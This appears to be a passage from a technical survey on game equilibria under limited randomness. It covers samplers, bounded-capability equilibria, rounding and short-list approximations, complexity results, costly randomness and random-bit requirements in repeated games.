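Each attempt gives Right with probability 1/2, Left with probability 1/8 and a restart with probability 3/8, so Right is four times as likely as Left. An attempt takes 1.75 flips on average, and a draw takes an average of 8/5 attempts, so the whole draw takes 1.75 × 8/5 = 2.8 flips on average.

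The Knuth–Yao sampler uses the binary digits of the two probabilities, 4/5 = 0.11001100… for Right and 1/5 = 0.00110011… for Left. A 1 in the dth place of an action's probability means that one sequence of d coin flips selects that action. Each place has a 1 in exactly one of the two expansions, so Column can flip until the first heads. Column plays Right if it comes on flip 1 or 2, and Left if it comes on flip 3 or 4. After four tails the digits repeat, so Column starts again. In each round of up to four flips, the chance of selecting Left is 1/8 + 1/16 = 3/16 and the chance of selecting either action is 15/16, so Column plays Left with probability (3/16)/(15/16) = 1/5. Column uses 2 flips on average.

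### Trading memory for flips

The Knuth–Yao sampler can need a very large decision tree because the digits may take a very long time to repeat. Saad and colleagues show that the tree can have as many as C − 1 levels. Orzech and Rinard's game with 11 actions reaches this maximum, since its C is 131 and the binary digits of 1/131 repeat only every 130 places. The Fast Loaded Dice Roller needs 8 levels for the same strategy. For 100 actions it needs at most 60, while a full Knuth–Yao tree could be far too large to build. A program can compute the Knuth–Yao tree's branches as it goes rather than store them all, which saves memory but makes each draw slower.

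Draper and Saad's rejection sampler, the Amplified Loaded Dice Roller, needs fewer than H + 2 flips on average and doesn't require a large tree. It multiplies all the weights by a constant before running the Fast Loaded Dice Roller, which makes restarts rarer. For Column's weights of 1 and 4, the constant is 12. The new weights are 12 and 48 out of 64, leaving 4 for a restart, and the tree is the same as Knuth and Yao's. In general, this sampler's tree has twice as many levels as the Fast Loaded Dice Roller's.

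The alias method, which many software libraries use, instead prepares one cell per action, each holding at most two actions and a weight. To draw a move, it picks a cell uniformly and then uses the weight to choose between the two actions. Drawing is fast, but the number of coin flips depends on the number of actions, even if one of them is almost certain. The cells also take about 2n log n bits on top of the list of weights, according to *Sampling in Space Restricted Settings*.

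The table compares the methods. Memory is given up to a constant factor, and logarithms are base 2. The last column shows each method applied to player 1's strategy in the eight-action game.

| Sampler | Memory | Average flips, in general | Average flips for C = 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion with blocks of flips | n log C | under 2⌈log C⌉ | 11.29 |
| Alias method | n log C | under ⌈log n⌉ + 3 | under 5 |
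| Knuth–Yao, stored tree | nC log n | under H + 2 | 3.88 |
| Knuth–Yao, computed as needed | n log C | under H + 2 | 3.88 |
| Fast Loaded Dice Roller | n log C log n | under H + 6 | 6.59 |
| Amplified Loaded Dice Roller | n log C log n | under H + 2 | 3.88 |

Over many draws, a player can bring its average number of flips per draw closer to the entropy by saving randomness it would otherwise throw away. Draper, Harris and Saad illustrate this with a six-sided die. Three flips have eight equally likely results. Six are assigned to the faces and two trigger a restart, so a roll takes 4 flips on average. The two restart results are equally likely, so the one that occurred can replace a coin flip in the next attempt, which lowers the average to 11/3.

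In *Efficient Online Random Sampling via Randomness Recycling*, Draper and Saad (2025) carry such leftovers from one draw to the next. Their method's average number of flips per draw comes within any chosen ε of the entropy, and storing the leftovers takes on the order of log(C/ε) bits of memory. With ε = 0.1, player 1 uses fewer than 2.9 flips per draw in the long run, compared with 3 for player 2. In *Space–Entropy Lower Bounds for Random Sampling*, Draper and Saad (2026) prove that some memory is unavoidable, since even repeated draws with probability 1/3 require a stored state on the order of log(1/ε) bits.

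## What happens when a player cannot represent its equilibrium strategy?

A player whose capability is too small for its equilibrium strategy has to play something else. Orzech and Rinard model this with a bounded-randomness game, which keeps the original actions and payoffs but limits player 1 to distributions x with C(x) ≤ c₁ and player 2 to distributions y with C(y) ≤ c₂. They prove that this game has an equilibrium exactly when the original game has an equilibrium within these limits.

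The proof relies on every player being able to represent every pure strategy, since pure strategies have C = 1. Suppose (x, y) is an equilibrium of the bounded game. Then neither player gains by switching to any pure strategy. A mixed strategy's payoff is an average of the payoffs of pure strategies, so neither player gains by switching to a mixed strategy either, including one it can't represent. So (x, y) is an equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, if each player can represent its strategy in an equilibrium of the original game, those strategies are also an equilibrium of the bounded game, because the limits only remove possible deviations.

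Limited capability can therefore remove equilibria but never create new ones. The same argument works for ε-equilibria, since a player's regret depends only on its best pure reply.

Both strategies must come from the same equilibrium, so it isn't enough for each player to reach its own minimum, C₁ or C₂. For example, we can combine the earlier 2×2 game, which has a prize of 5 for Row, with a copy that exchanges the players' roles. Each player chooses among the four actions of the two games, and both earn 0 if they choose from different games. One equilibrium uses only the original game and requires C = 2 for Row and C = 5 for Column. Another uses only the copy and requires C = 5 for Row and C = 2 for Column. In the only other equilibrium, both players mix all four actions, so each needs a C of at least 4. C₁ and C₂ are therefore both 2, but two players with capability 2 have no equilibrium.

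### Why Nash's proof fails

Nash's proof applies Brouwer's theorem to the set of all mixed strategies, which is convex, so it contains every weighted average of its points. A capability limit leaves only separate points, which do not form a convex set. With two actions and capability 2, a player has three strategies, (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1). The average of the first two is (3/4, 1/4), which has C = 4 and so exceeds the player's limit.

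Nash's map can send a strategy in this set to one outside it. Suppose both players in matching pennies show heads. Column loses a penny and would win one by switching to tails, a gain of 2, so the map raises its probability of tails from 0 to 2/(1 + 2) = 2/3. That strategy has C = 3, so a player with capability 2 cannot represent it. Nash's proof therefore fails at capability 2, although matching pennies still has its equilibrium there. But the eight-action game with C₁ = 34 has no equilibrium if player 1 has capability 33, however capable player 2 is.

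If a player could choose at random among its permitted strategies, it could produce the mixes that lie between them. But that choice would need probabilities of its own, and the resulting mixes are ones the player is not supposed to be able to represent.

### What player 1 loses at capability 33

Without an equilibrium, some player can always gain by switching, but the gain may be tiny. Rounding player 1's strategy in the eight-action game to 32nds gives

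x = (5, 2, 3, 1, 4, 5, 4, 8) / 32

Player 2's first three actions now earn it 8/32 and the other five earn 9/32. If player 2 still mixes equally, it earns 69/256 on average when it could earn 72/256, so its regret is 3/256, or about 0.012. Player 1 has no regret, because all its actions earn 1/8 against an equal mix. If player 1 instead mixes equally too, player 2's regret rises to 5/64, or about 0.078.

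Player 1 can use its full capability of 33 by keeping the numerators of its exact strategy but lowering the last from 9 to 8. Player 2's first action then earns 1/33 less than each of its other actions, so an equal mix of all eight has a regret of 1/264, or about 0.004. No strategy within capability 33 gives this mix a lower regret, because player 2's eight payoffs are all equal only under the exact strategy, and otherwise at least one is 1/33 or more below the best.

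In the constant-sum version, player 1 bears the loss itself, because whatever player 2 gains comes from player 1. At equilibrium, player 2 wins with probability 9/34. Against the strategy with probabilities in 32nds, player 2 can win with probability 9/32, which lowers player 1's expected payoff by about 0.017 per game. An equal mix lowers it by about 0.110.

A much coarser strategy does better than either:

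x = (3, 1, 1, 0, 2, 2, 2, 4) / 15

Every action of Player 2 earns 4/15 against this strategy, except the fifth, which earns 3/15. Player 1 therefore loses 4/15 − 9/34 = 1/510, or about 0.002. No strategy within capability 33 can lose less, because 4/15 is the smallest fraction above 9/34 with a denominator of 33 or lower.

| Player 1's strategy | C | Player 2's regret if it mixes equally (imitation game) | Player 1's loss against the best reply (constant-sum game) |
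|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 2, 3, 1, 4, 5, 4, 9) / 34 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| (6, 2, 3, 1, 4, 5, 4, 8) / 33 | 33 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| (5, 2, 3, 1, 4, 5, 4, 8) / 32 | 32 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| (3, 1, 1, 0, 2, 2, 2, 4) / 15 | 15 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Equal mix | 8 | 0.078 | 0.110 |

The strategy in 15ths leaves out action 4 and is farther from the equilibrium strategy than the one in 32nds, but it loses only about an eighth as much. Its total variation distance from equilibrium, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two strategies' probabilities, is 0.065, compared with 0.035 for the strategy in 32nds. The opponent's best reply determines the loss, so a player with only a few random bits should choose the strategy with the smallest loss rather than the one nearest to equilibrium.

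As these imitation games grow, exact play matters less, even though it becomes exponentially more complex. Suppose player 1 replaces its exact strategy with an equal mix over n actions, and player 2 also mixes equally. Player 2's best action wins against three of player 1's actions, for a payoff of 3/n. Player 2's payoff table contains 3n − 5 ones, so its average payoff is (3n − 5)/n². Its regret is the difference between these payoffs, 5/n², which is 0.0005 with 100 actions.

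### How many bits are enough in any game

A similar guarantee holds for every two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1. A player can store each probability of an exact equilibrium with b binary digits by rounding it down to a multiple of 2^−b. The rounded probabilities usually add up to less than one, so the player adds the missing units of 2^−b, one each, to actions whose probabilities fell. With b = 5 in the eight-action game, rounding down gives (5, 1, 2, 0, 3, 4, 3, 8)/32, which is six units short. Adding one unit to each of the six actions whose probabilities fell most gives the strategy in 32nds above.

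Rounding changes each probability by less than 2^−b, so the total variation distance between the original and rounded strategies is less than n × 2^−b / 2. If payoffs are between 0 and 1, rounding one player's strategy changes the expected payoff of each of the other player's actions by at most this distance.

Now suppose both players round. At the exact equilibrium, every action that player 1 uses earns the same payoff v, and no action earns more. After player 2 rounds, player 1's best reply earns less than v + n × 2^−b / 2. Player 1's own rounding never adds an action that it didn't use before, so its mix still earns more than v − n × 2^−b / 2. Its regret is therefore below n × 2^−b, and so is player 2's by the same argument. For an ε-equilibrium it is enough to have

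b ≥ log₂(n / ε)

For 1,000 actions and ε = 0.001, the bound gives 20 bits per probability. In Orzech and Rinard's game of that size, the exact numerators take roughly 550 bits each before reducing the fractions. Making ε ten times smaller adds only three or four bits. The bound is also pessimistic. For eight actions and five bits, it allows a regret of 0.25, but the actual regret was 0.012.

Better rounding methods help when bits are scarce. *Optimal Approximate Sampling from Discrete Probability Distributions* (2020) presents samplers that use the closest possible approximation to a target distribution at a given precision, under a chosen measure of error. In its experiments, these samplers were up to 1,000 to 10,000 times more accurate than two other limited-precision samplers and used up to ten times fewer random bits. The closest distribution does not always have the least regret, though,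 as the example with 15ths shows.

### Short lists instead of long fractions

Rounding brings the capability that a player needs down from exponential in n to about n/ε. For large n and moderate ε, it can go much lower. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003), in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies*, proved that every two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1 has an ε-equilibrium in which each player chooses uniformly from a list of k actions, possibly with repeats, for any

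k ≥ 12 ln n / ε²

Such a strategy has a C of at most k and a support of at most k actions. The result extends Lipton and Young's theorem on zero-sum games to games where the players' interests are only partly opposed.

The proof draws the lists at random. Start from an exact equilibrium (x, y), draw k actions from x to make player 1's list and k actions from y to make player 2's. The players' payoffs from these lists should be close to their equilibrium payoffs, provided that two things happen:

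- Each player's payoff from playing list against list is within ε/2 of its equilibrium payoff.
- No action earns more than ε/2 above what it earned against the opponent's exact strategy.

If both conditions hold, the lists form an ε-equilibrium, because an action that earned at most v against the exact strategy now earns at most v + ε/2, and the player's own list earns at least v − ε/2.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent draws can stray from its expected value. By this inequality, the first condition fails for a given player with probability at most 4e^(−kε²/8), and the second fails for a given action with probability at most e^(−kε²/2). With k = 12 ln n / ε², the probabilities for both players and all 2n actions add up to at most 8/n^1.5 + 2/n⁵, which is less than 1 once n is at least 5. Some pair of lists must therefore meet every condition. Each player's payoff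 also stays within ε of its payoff at the exact equilibrium.

With a million actions and ε = 0.1, each list has 16,579 entries. At 20 bits per entry, a list takes about 41 kilobytes, compared with 3 megabytes for a full table of rounded probabilities. When ε is small enough, the list is larger than the table, because its length k grows with 1/ε². For 1,000 actions and ε = 0.001, the list needs 83 million entries by the formula, while 20 bits for each of the table's 1,000 probabilities would be enough.

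If the players only want to earn nearly their equilibrium payoffs, lists of k ≥ 5/ε² entries are enough, however many actions the game has. For ε = 0.1, that is 500 entries. But a player may then gain a lot by switching to another strategy, so Lipton and colleagues suggest that the players would have to sign a treaty and watch for violations.

They also identify a class of games in which small supports are enough for exact equilibrium. If player 2's payoff matrix has rank r, meaning that r of its rows generate all the others by addition and scaling, then player 1 has an equilibrium strategy that uses at most r + 1 actions. This doesn't help in Orzech and Rinard's games, because the matrix that makes player 1's strategy complex has full rank.

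### How short can the lists be?

Players need very little ability to randomize to reach ε = 1/2. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) describes a method by Constantinos Daskalakis, Aranyak Mehta and Christos Papadimitriou that works in any two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1. The method starts with any action for player 1, then finds player 2's best reply to it and player 1's best reply to that. Player 2 plays its best reply, and player 1 plays its original action and its best reply with probability 1/2 each.

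Player 1 plays its best reply half of the time, so its regret is at most 1/2. Player 2's regret is also at most 1/2, because half of the time it faces the action that it was replying to. Player 1 needs C = 2, and player 2 needs only a pure strategy.

Tomas Feder, Hamid Nazerzadeh and Amin Saberi proved in 2007 that players may need supports of order log n to bring both their regrets below 1/2, as Orzech and Rinard report. A table filled at random with 0s and 1s shows why. Player 1 earns the entry and player 2 earns one minus the entry. Suppose player 2 uses only s actions. A given row has 1s in all s of those columns with probability 2^−s, so when s is somewhat below log₂ n, a large table almost certainly has such a row for every choice of s columns. Player 1 can then earn 1 every time by playing that row. By the same reasoning, player 2 can earn 1 every time if player 1 uses too few actions.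 Suppose both use too few, and player 1 earns u while player 2 earns 1 − u. Their regrets are then 1 − u and u, so at least one of them has a regret of 1/2 or more.

For a fixed ε below 1/2, Lipton and colleagues' lists are therefore as short as they can be in general, up to a constant factor. But many games are easier than these worst cases. In the example, a single random table sets both players' payoffs. *Approximate Nash Equilibria of Imitation Games* (Murhekar and Mehta, 2020) cites a proof that if the two players' payoffs are instead random and independent of each other, the probability that there is an exact equilibrium in which each player mixes just two actions approaches 1 as n grows. The exact probabilities may still take many digits to write, but each player has only one number to round.

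### Does a player need the exact strategy in order to round it?

Orzech and Rinard acknowledge that rounding an equilibrium strategy gives an ε-equilibrium that takes fewer bits. But they argue that a player who cannot store the exact strategy cannot know it either, "as knowledge implies storage", and so has nothing to round. The player would have to search for an ε-equilibrium directly, which can be very hard. They cite Aviad Rubinstein's proof that this problem is PPAD-complete for small constant ε, and a result that it is also PPAD-complete in imitation games when ε = 1/n^c for any positive c.

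These results support the argument less than they first appear to, because the games differ. Rubinstein's proof, which first circulated as *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014), concerns games with many players, each of whom has two actions and interacts with at most three others. Orzech and Rinard's games have two players with many actions.

For two players and a fixed ε, an algorithm can search faster by trying every pair of short lists, since Lipton and colleagues' theorem guarantees that some pair works. This takes time n^O(log n), which is more than any fixed power of n but far less than exponential. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, showed that for a small enough ε no algorithm can be much faster, assuming that the standard PPAD problem takes nearly exponential time. Under the same assumption, the two-player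 problem with fixed ε cannot be PPAD-complete, because the search would then solve every PPAD problem faster than the assumption allows. Chen, Deng and Teng, in *Computing Nash Equilibria*, proved that the two-player problem is PPAD-complete when ε shrinks as a power of n.

Even the faster search is slow. With 100 actions and ε = 0.5, there are more than 10¹⁶⁰ pairs of lists to try. Algorithms that run in polynomial time have weaker guarantees. The best guarantee for general two-player games was ε = 0.3393 for fifteen years, then 1/3 until October 2026, when Li and Li lowered it to about 0.3095. They used OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which proposed and refined candidate algorithms and developed the proof.

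*Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026), from the same month, reached 0.2929 for symmetric games, in which both players have the same actions and payoffs. Its method shows how far zero-sum games can help with other games. Let A(i, k) be a player's payoff from action i against action k. The method sets up an auxiliary zero-sum game in which the first side chooses a pair of actions (i, j), the second side chooses k, and the first side receives A(i, k) − A(k, j). Let v be the first side's equilibrium payoff.

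If both players of the original game use the second side's optimal mix, neither player's regret exceeds v. The first side's optimal mix over pairs gives another strategy, which plays each action as often as that mix names it first. When both players use this strategy, each earns at least 2v, and since no payoff exceeds 1, neither player's regret exceeds 1 − 2v. The smaller of v and 1 − 2v is at most 1/3. Jaillet and Farina lower this bound to 0.2929 by adjusting the strategy derived from pairs in small steps, each of which requires solving one more zero-sum game.

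A regret of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 is large compared with the 0.078 that resulted from mixing equally in the eight-action game. These worst-case guarantees support Orzech and Rinard's view that an agent on its own in an arbitrary large game may not quickly find a good approximation.

The situation is better in imitation games, the class Orzech and Rinard use to show the gap. Murhekar and Mehta prove the hardness result for ε = 1/n^c, but the same paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed ε, which Orzech and Rinard leave out. To describe the algorithm in Orzech and Rinard's notation, where player 1 is the imitator, let m be 1/ε rounded up.

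1. Try every set of fewer than m actions. Let player 2 mix equally over the set, and use linear programming to look for a strategy of player 1 that completes an exact equilibrium.
2. If that fails, try every set of exactly m actions. Let player 2 mix equally over the set, and look for a strategy of player 1 that makes all m actions best replies for player 2.

In the second case, player 2 has no regret. Player 1 can't earn more than 1/m from any action, so its regret is at most ε. The number of sets grows as n^O(1/ε). This is polynomial for fixed ε, but with 100 actions and ε = 0.1 there are about 17 trillion sets.

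Orzech and Rinard's games don't require even this. Playing every action with equal probability leaves a regret of only 5/n². The exact equilibrium uses every action, so a player who knows this can find it by solving n linear equations. A player could also compute the numerators one at a time from their recurrence, rounding each one and then discarding it. In the game with 1,000 actions, it would need to store only a few 550-bit numbers at a time.

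Linear programming finds an exact equilibrium of a constant-sum game in polynomial time. A player can also build a good approximation without first computing the exact strategy. Multiplicative weights, a standard learning method, keeps a weight on each of the opponent's n actions. In each round, the player finds its best reply to the current weights, adds that reply to a list, and raises the weights of the opponent's actions that do well against it. After about ln n / (2ε²) rounds, a player that chooses uniformly at random from the list comes within ε of its equilibrium payoff. For 1,000 actions and ε = 0.05, the list has about 1,400 entries.

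The argument that a player must store its exact strategy because it must know it also assumes that the player finds the strategy itself. An AI agent's developer can compute an equilibrium on a large machine, round it to 20 bits per action, and install only the rounded table in the agent, which never needs to know the exact strategy. In Orzech and Rinard's model, the agent's capability is too small for an exact equilibrium, but it still plays one to within 0.001.

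In the remaining large games, those that are neither constant-sum nor otherwise easy to solve, the developer may also fail to find an equilibrium, even an approximate one. The obstacle is computing time. A player with unlimited randomness would face it too, so limited randomness isn't the cause.

### When randomness has a price

A capability limit rules out some strategies and puts no penalty on the rest. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) instead let players use any program but penalize them for the computation. Each player chooses a program rather than a strategy, and the player's payoff depends on the moves and on the computational resources the programs use.

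Their main example is rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A player's payoff is reduced by 1 if its program always makes the same move and by 2 if its program randomises. This game has no equilibrium. Whatever the opponent does, some pure strategy earns at least as much as any mix before the reduction and has a smaller reduction, so no player randomises in equilibrium. But if neither player randomises, at least one of them can do better by switching to another move.

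Even a tiny payoff penalty for randomising removes a mixed equilibrium, because a player at that equilibrium is indifferent between its actions and would switch to a pure strategy to avoid the penalty. This happens even when the required distribution is as simple as (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), whereas a capability limit removes the equilibrium only if the player can't represent the distribution. The loss is again limited, this time by the size of the penalty. If randomising lowers a player's payoff by δ relative to a fixed move and both players mix equally anyway, each could gain only δ by switching, so they are at a δ-equilibrium.

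Halpern and Pass also describe a version of rock-paper-scissors in which computation lowers a player's payoff only after the first 10,000 steps. This game has no equilibrium either, because no fixed number of fair coin flips produces a probability of exactly 1/3. But a player can flip twice, assign three of the four results to the three moves, and flip twice again if the fourth comes up. If it still has no move after 10,000 flips, it plays rock. An opponent who always plays paper then gains an average of 2^−10,000 per game, which is too little for anyone to detect.

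This second version rules out different strategies than Orzech and Rinard's version does. A player with capability 3 can store the distribution (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) exactly, but a player with 10,000 coin flips cannot produce it, because the probabilities it can produce are all multiples of 1/2^10,000.

Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists under natural conditions if randomising does not itself lower a player's payoff, even when other computation does. The player can then mix its programs in any proportions, which restores the convex set that Nash's argument relies on.

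Costly randomness has been used to explain why people randomise imperfectly, for example in penalty kicks and tennis serves. A player's moves only have to look random to an opponent who puts limited effort into predicting them. A switching cost above ε can also make an ε-equilibrium exact, because no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. In the eight-action game with player 1 limited to capability 33, a switching cost of 0.004 would be enough to keep player 2 mixing equally.

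## How many random bits does repeated play need?

A single move takes only a few random bits on average, but a player in a repeated game has to draw a new move every round, so a limited supply can run out. Over n rounds of matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to flip a fair coin every round, so each needs n random bits. In a γ-equilibrium, neither player can raise their average payoff per round by more than γ by changing strategy. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) shows that if both players have the same number of bits, a γ-equilibrium exists exactly when each has at least (1 − γ)n.

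### Each missing coin costs a penny

Suppose Column has m fair coin flips to use over n rounds. Row knows Column's program but not how the coins will land, so it faces 2^m equally likely versions of Column. Row keeps a list of the versions that fit Column's moves so far, and in each round it plays the action that wins against the majority of them.

If a fraction p of the listed versions make the majority move, Row wins the round with probability p and earns 2p − 1 pennies on average. Column's move also rules out the versions that would have played differently. On average, this tells Row H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits about Column's coins. For every p from 1/2 to 1,

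2p − 1 + H(p) ≥ 1

If the list is evenly split, Row wins nothing on average but learns one bit, while a list whose versions all agree gives Row a penny and no new information. Row's pennies and bits therefore add up to at least n over the game. Row can learn at most m bits, so Row wins at least n − m pennies on average.

Such an opponent can thus win at least 100 pennies from a player with 900 coins for 1,000 rounds, or 0.1 per round. The player can keep the loss to that amount by flipping a coin in each of the first 900 rounds and playing fixed moves in the last 100. Suppose both players do this, and in the last 100 rounds Row always shows heads while Column alternates between heads and tails. Each wins 50 of those rounds, but either could win all 100 by changing its moves. Both therefore have a regret of 0.1 per round, so this is a 0.1-equilibrium.

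If both players have the same supply of fewer than 900 coins, no 0.1-equilibrium exists. Each player's best reply earns at least the other's shortfall, and the players' actual payoffs sum to zero. Their regrets therefore add up to at least the sum of the two shortfalls, so at least one regret exceeds 0.1.

Budinich and Fortnow remark that a similar result holds when the players have different numbers of coins, but the threshold of 900 doesn't apply to each player separately. Suppose Column has only 850 coins and shows heads in the last 150 rounds, while Row flips a coin in 950 rounds and shows heads in the last 50. Row wins 50 pennies but could have won 150, and Column loses 50 but could have won 50. Each player's regret is 0.1, although Column is 150 coins short of one per round.

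If later rounds count for less, a finite supply of random bits can be enough for endless play. Suppose each round is worth 1% less than the one before, so that winning every round from now on is worth 100 pennies today. By Budinich and Fortnow's formula, 688 coins are enough for an equilibrium in which neither player can gain more than 0.1 pennies in total by changing strategy. The players flip coins for 688 rounds and then play fixed moves, because the remaining rounds are worth almost nothing.

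### Games that need fresh randomness every round

*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extends the result on exact equilibria from matching pennies to a much larger class of games, including all two-player zero-sum games. In these games, every equilibrium of the one-round game gives all players exactly their minmax payoffs. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff that the other players can hold it to when it replies as well as it can. If a player needs at least β bits of entropy in every equilibrium of the one-round game, it needs at least βn bits in every equilibrium of the n-round game.

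The proof starts from the last point in the game that the players can actually reach where they don't play a one-round equilibrium. At that point, some player can gain by switching its move. Afterwards it can guarantee itself the minmax payoff, which is all it would have got from the remaining rounds anyway. The others therefore can't punish the switch, so the original strategies were not an equilibrium.

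The condition also covers some games that aren't zero-sum. In the 2×2 game with a prize of 8, Row's equilibrium payoff of 15/8 and Column's of 3/2 equal their minmax payoffs, so Row needs 1 bit of entropy per round and Column needs 0.54. Orzech and Rinard's eight-action game meets the condition too, and player 1 needs 2.78 bits per round. Since that game has only one equilibrium, player 1 must also play the exact distribution with C = 34 in every round, and repetition doesn't make its task easier.

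Settling for an approximate equilibrium reduces the need for random bits only to a limited extent. Hubáček and colleagues show that in any two-player zero-sum game whose equilibrium requires randomness, a player short of a fixed fraction of the bits loses at least some fixed amount per round against the best reply, however long the game lasts.

### Threats can replace coin flips

In other games, a few random bits are enough for any number of rounds. Hubáček and colleagues give an example that adds two actions to matching pennies:

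| | Cooperate | Heads | Tails | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | −3, 6 | −3, 6 | −3, −3 |
| Heads | 6, −3 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Tails | 6, −3 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −3, −3 |
| Punish | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | −4, −4 |

When the game is played once, it has a single equilibrium, in which both players play Heads and Tails with equal probability and earn 0 on average. Over n rounds, they can instead both cooperate until the last round and flip a coin only then. If either player deviates, the other plays Punish in every remaining round.

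A player that switches to Heads while the other cooperates earns 6 instead of 3 in that round, but at most −3 in every later round. If it switches in the second-to-last round, it gains 3 in that round and loses 3 in the last, so it breaks even. If it switches any earlier, it loses more than it gains. The plan is therefore an equilibrium that uses one coin flip per player, whether the game lasts 10 rounds or a million. The players earn nearly 3 per round, whereas flipping coins in every round would earn them nothing.

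The last round matters because both players expect a payoff of 0 from it, which punishment would reduce to −3. In general, Hubáček and colleagues prove that a constant amount of randomness is enough under two conditions. Each player must have some one-round equilibrium that gives it more than its minmax payoff, and some schedule of fixed actions must give every player at least its minmax payoff. The players follow the schedule for most of the game and play the mixed equilibria only in a fixed number of rounds at the end.

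These threats may not be believable. Punish earns the punisher at most −3 a round, while going back to coin flips could earn it 0. If each player ignores threats that the other would not want to carry out, both will flip coins in the last round whatever has happened before. Their play in the second-last round then can't affect the last, so they will flip coins in that round too, and by the same reasoning in every round, which again takes n coins. Hubáček and colleagues note that believable threats are possible if the one-round game has two equilibria and each player's payoff differs between them, because the players can then threaten to move to the worse one.

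Carrying out a threat can also require randomness. Hubáček and colleagues count only the entropy that players use when everyone follows the plan. Arthaud (2023), in *Playing repeated games with sublinear randomness*, argues that this suits players who find randomness hard to produce, but not players who can't produce it, since they couldn't carry out a punishment that needs a coin flip every round. Arthaud therefore also counts the randomness that players would use after someone departs from the plan.

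On this stricter count, Arthaud proves a 0–1 law. Either the repeated game has equilibria that use a constant amount of randomness, or in every equilibrium at least one player's randomness grows in proportion to n. No game can get by with, say, √n bits but not with a constant number. In a two-player game, constant randomness is enough if the one-round game has a pure equilibrium. If it has none, two conditions must both hold:

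- Some schedule of fixed actions gives each player, on average, at least as much as it could earn against the opponent's harshest single action.
- Some one-round equilibrium gives at least one player more than its minmax payoff.

The game with Punish meets both conditions, since a punished player can earn −3, cooperation yields 3 and the coin-flip equilibrium yields 0. Matching pennies fails the first condition because a player facing any fixed action can win every round. The schedule would therefore have to give both players 1, but their payoffs always add up to 0.

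### Half a bit per round

In *Repeated Games with Bounded Entropy*, Neyman and Okada (2000) calculated how much a player with limited randomness can guarantee itself in the long run in a repeated zero-sum game against an opponent without any limits. Let U(h) be the most the player can guarantee in a single round with a mixed strategy of entropy at most h. If it has h bits per round on average, its long-run guarantee is (cav U)(h), where cav U is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below U. The player can use more entropy in some rounds than in others, and cav U gives the best average it can reach this way.

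In matching pennies, a player with half a bit of randomness per round could flip a biased coin every time. A coin with half a bit of entropy lands on one side 89% of the time, so an opponent who bets on that side wins an average of 0.89 − 0.11 = 0.78 pennies per round. If the player instead flips a fair coin in half the rounds and plays a fixed move in the others, it breaks even on average in the coin-flip rounds and loses every fixed-move round, for an average loss of 0.5 pennies per round.

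| Entropy per round | Loss with the same biased coin every round | Loss with a fair coin in some rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 bits | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 bits | 0.37 | 0.10 |

The last column is the long-run value, and it agrees with Budinich and Fortnow's result of one penny lost per missing coin. Spreading the randomness thinly across rounds does worse because a coin's entropy stays high until the bias is quite large. A coin that lands on heads 68% of the time still has 0.9 bits of entropy, but an opponent wins 0.37 pennies a round against it.

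Neyman and Okada began using entropy while studying an earlier question about memory. Suppose a player can randomise only once, before the game, to choose a machine with at most m internal states, which then plays deterministically. The number of such machines is limited, so the choice contains at most about m log m bits of entropy. If m log m grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the payoff the player can guarantee in the long run falls to what it could guarantee with a single fixed action. In matching pennies, it would lose almost every round.

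A player may also receive its randomness gradually, from an imperfect source. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (Valizadeh and Gohari, 2019) describes 2002 work by Olivier Gossner and Nicolas Vieille on a player that sees one draw from a known source, such as a biased coin, before each round. If the coin lands on one side 89% of the time, a player that copies each flip loses 0.78 per round. The player can do better by saving up a long block of flips, converting them into about half as many nearly fair ones, and using those in the next block of rounds. Its loss then approaches 0.5 per round, the same as if it had received one fair flip every two rounds.

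Valizadeh and Gohari extend this model to a random source that leaks. Before each round, the player sees a draw X and the opponent sees a related signal Y. Only the conditional entropy H(X|Y) matters, which is the opponent's average uncertainty about X after seeing Y. For example, if the player flips a fair coin and the opponent's signal matches it 89% of the time, the player effectively has half a bit per round. Using each flip directly as a move would again lose 0.78. Combining many flips can reduce the loss to about 0.5, because the opponent's small uncertainty about each flip makes the combination much harder to predict.

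### Pseudorandom moves

These results assume an opponent with unlimited computing power. To predict a Column player with 900 coins by listing every possible version of Column, Row would have to track 2⁹⁰⁰ of them, which no physical computer could do. Budinich and Fortnow also consider players whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. These players need far fewer random bits if one-way functions exist.

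A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, because nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved in 1999 that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. They showed how to use a one-way function to build a generator that stretches n^δ random bits into n pseudorandom ones, for any positive δ.

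Suppose both players use such generators in matching pennies. If an efficient opponent could win noticeably more than half the time in some round, it would provide a test for telling the generator's output from true coin flips:

1. Take a sequence of n moves from an unknown source.
2. Simulate the opponent against this sequence.
3. Check whether the opponent wins that round.

The opponent wins the round exactly half the time against true coin flips. If it won noticeably more often against the generator, the test would distinguish the generator's output from true coin flips, but no efficient test can do that when the generator is good. So neither player can gain more than a tiny amount by switching to another efficient strategy. For large n, this amount is smaller than one divided by any chosen power of n.

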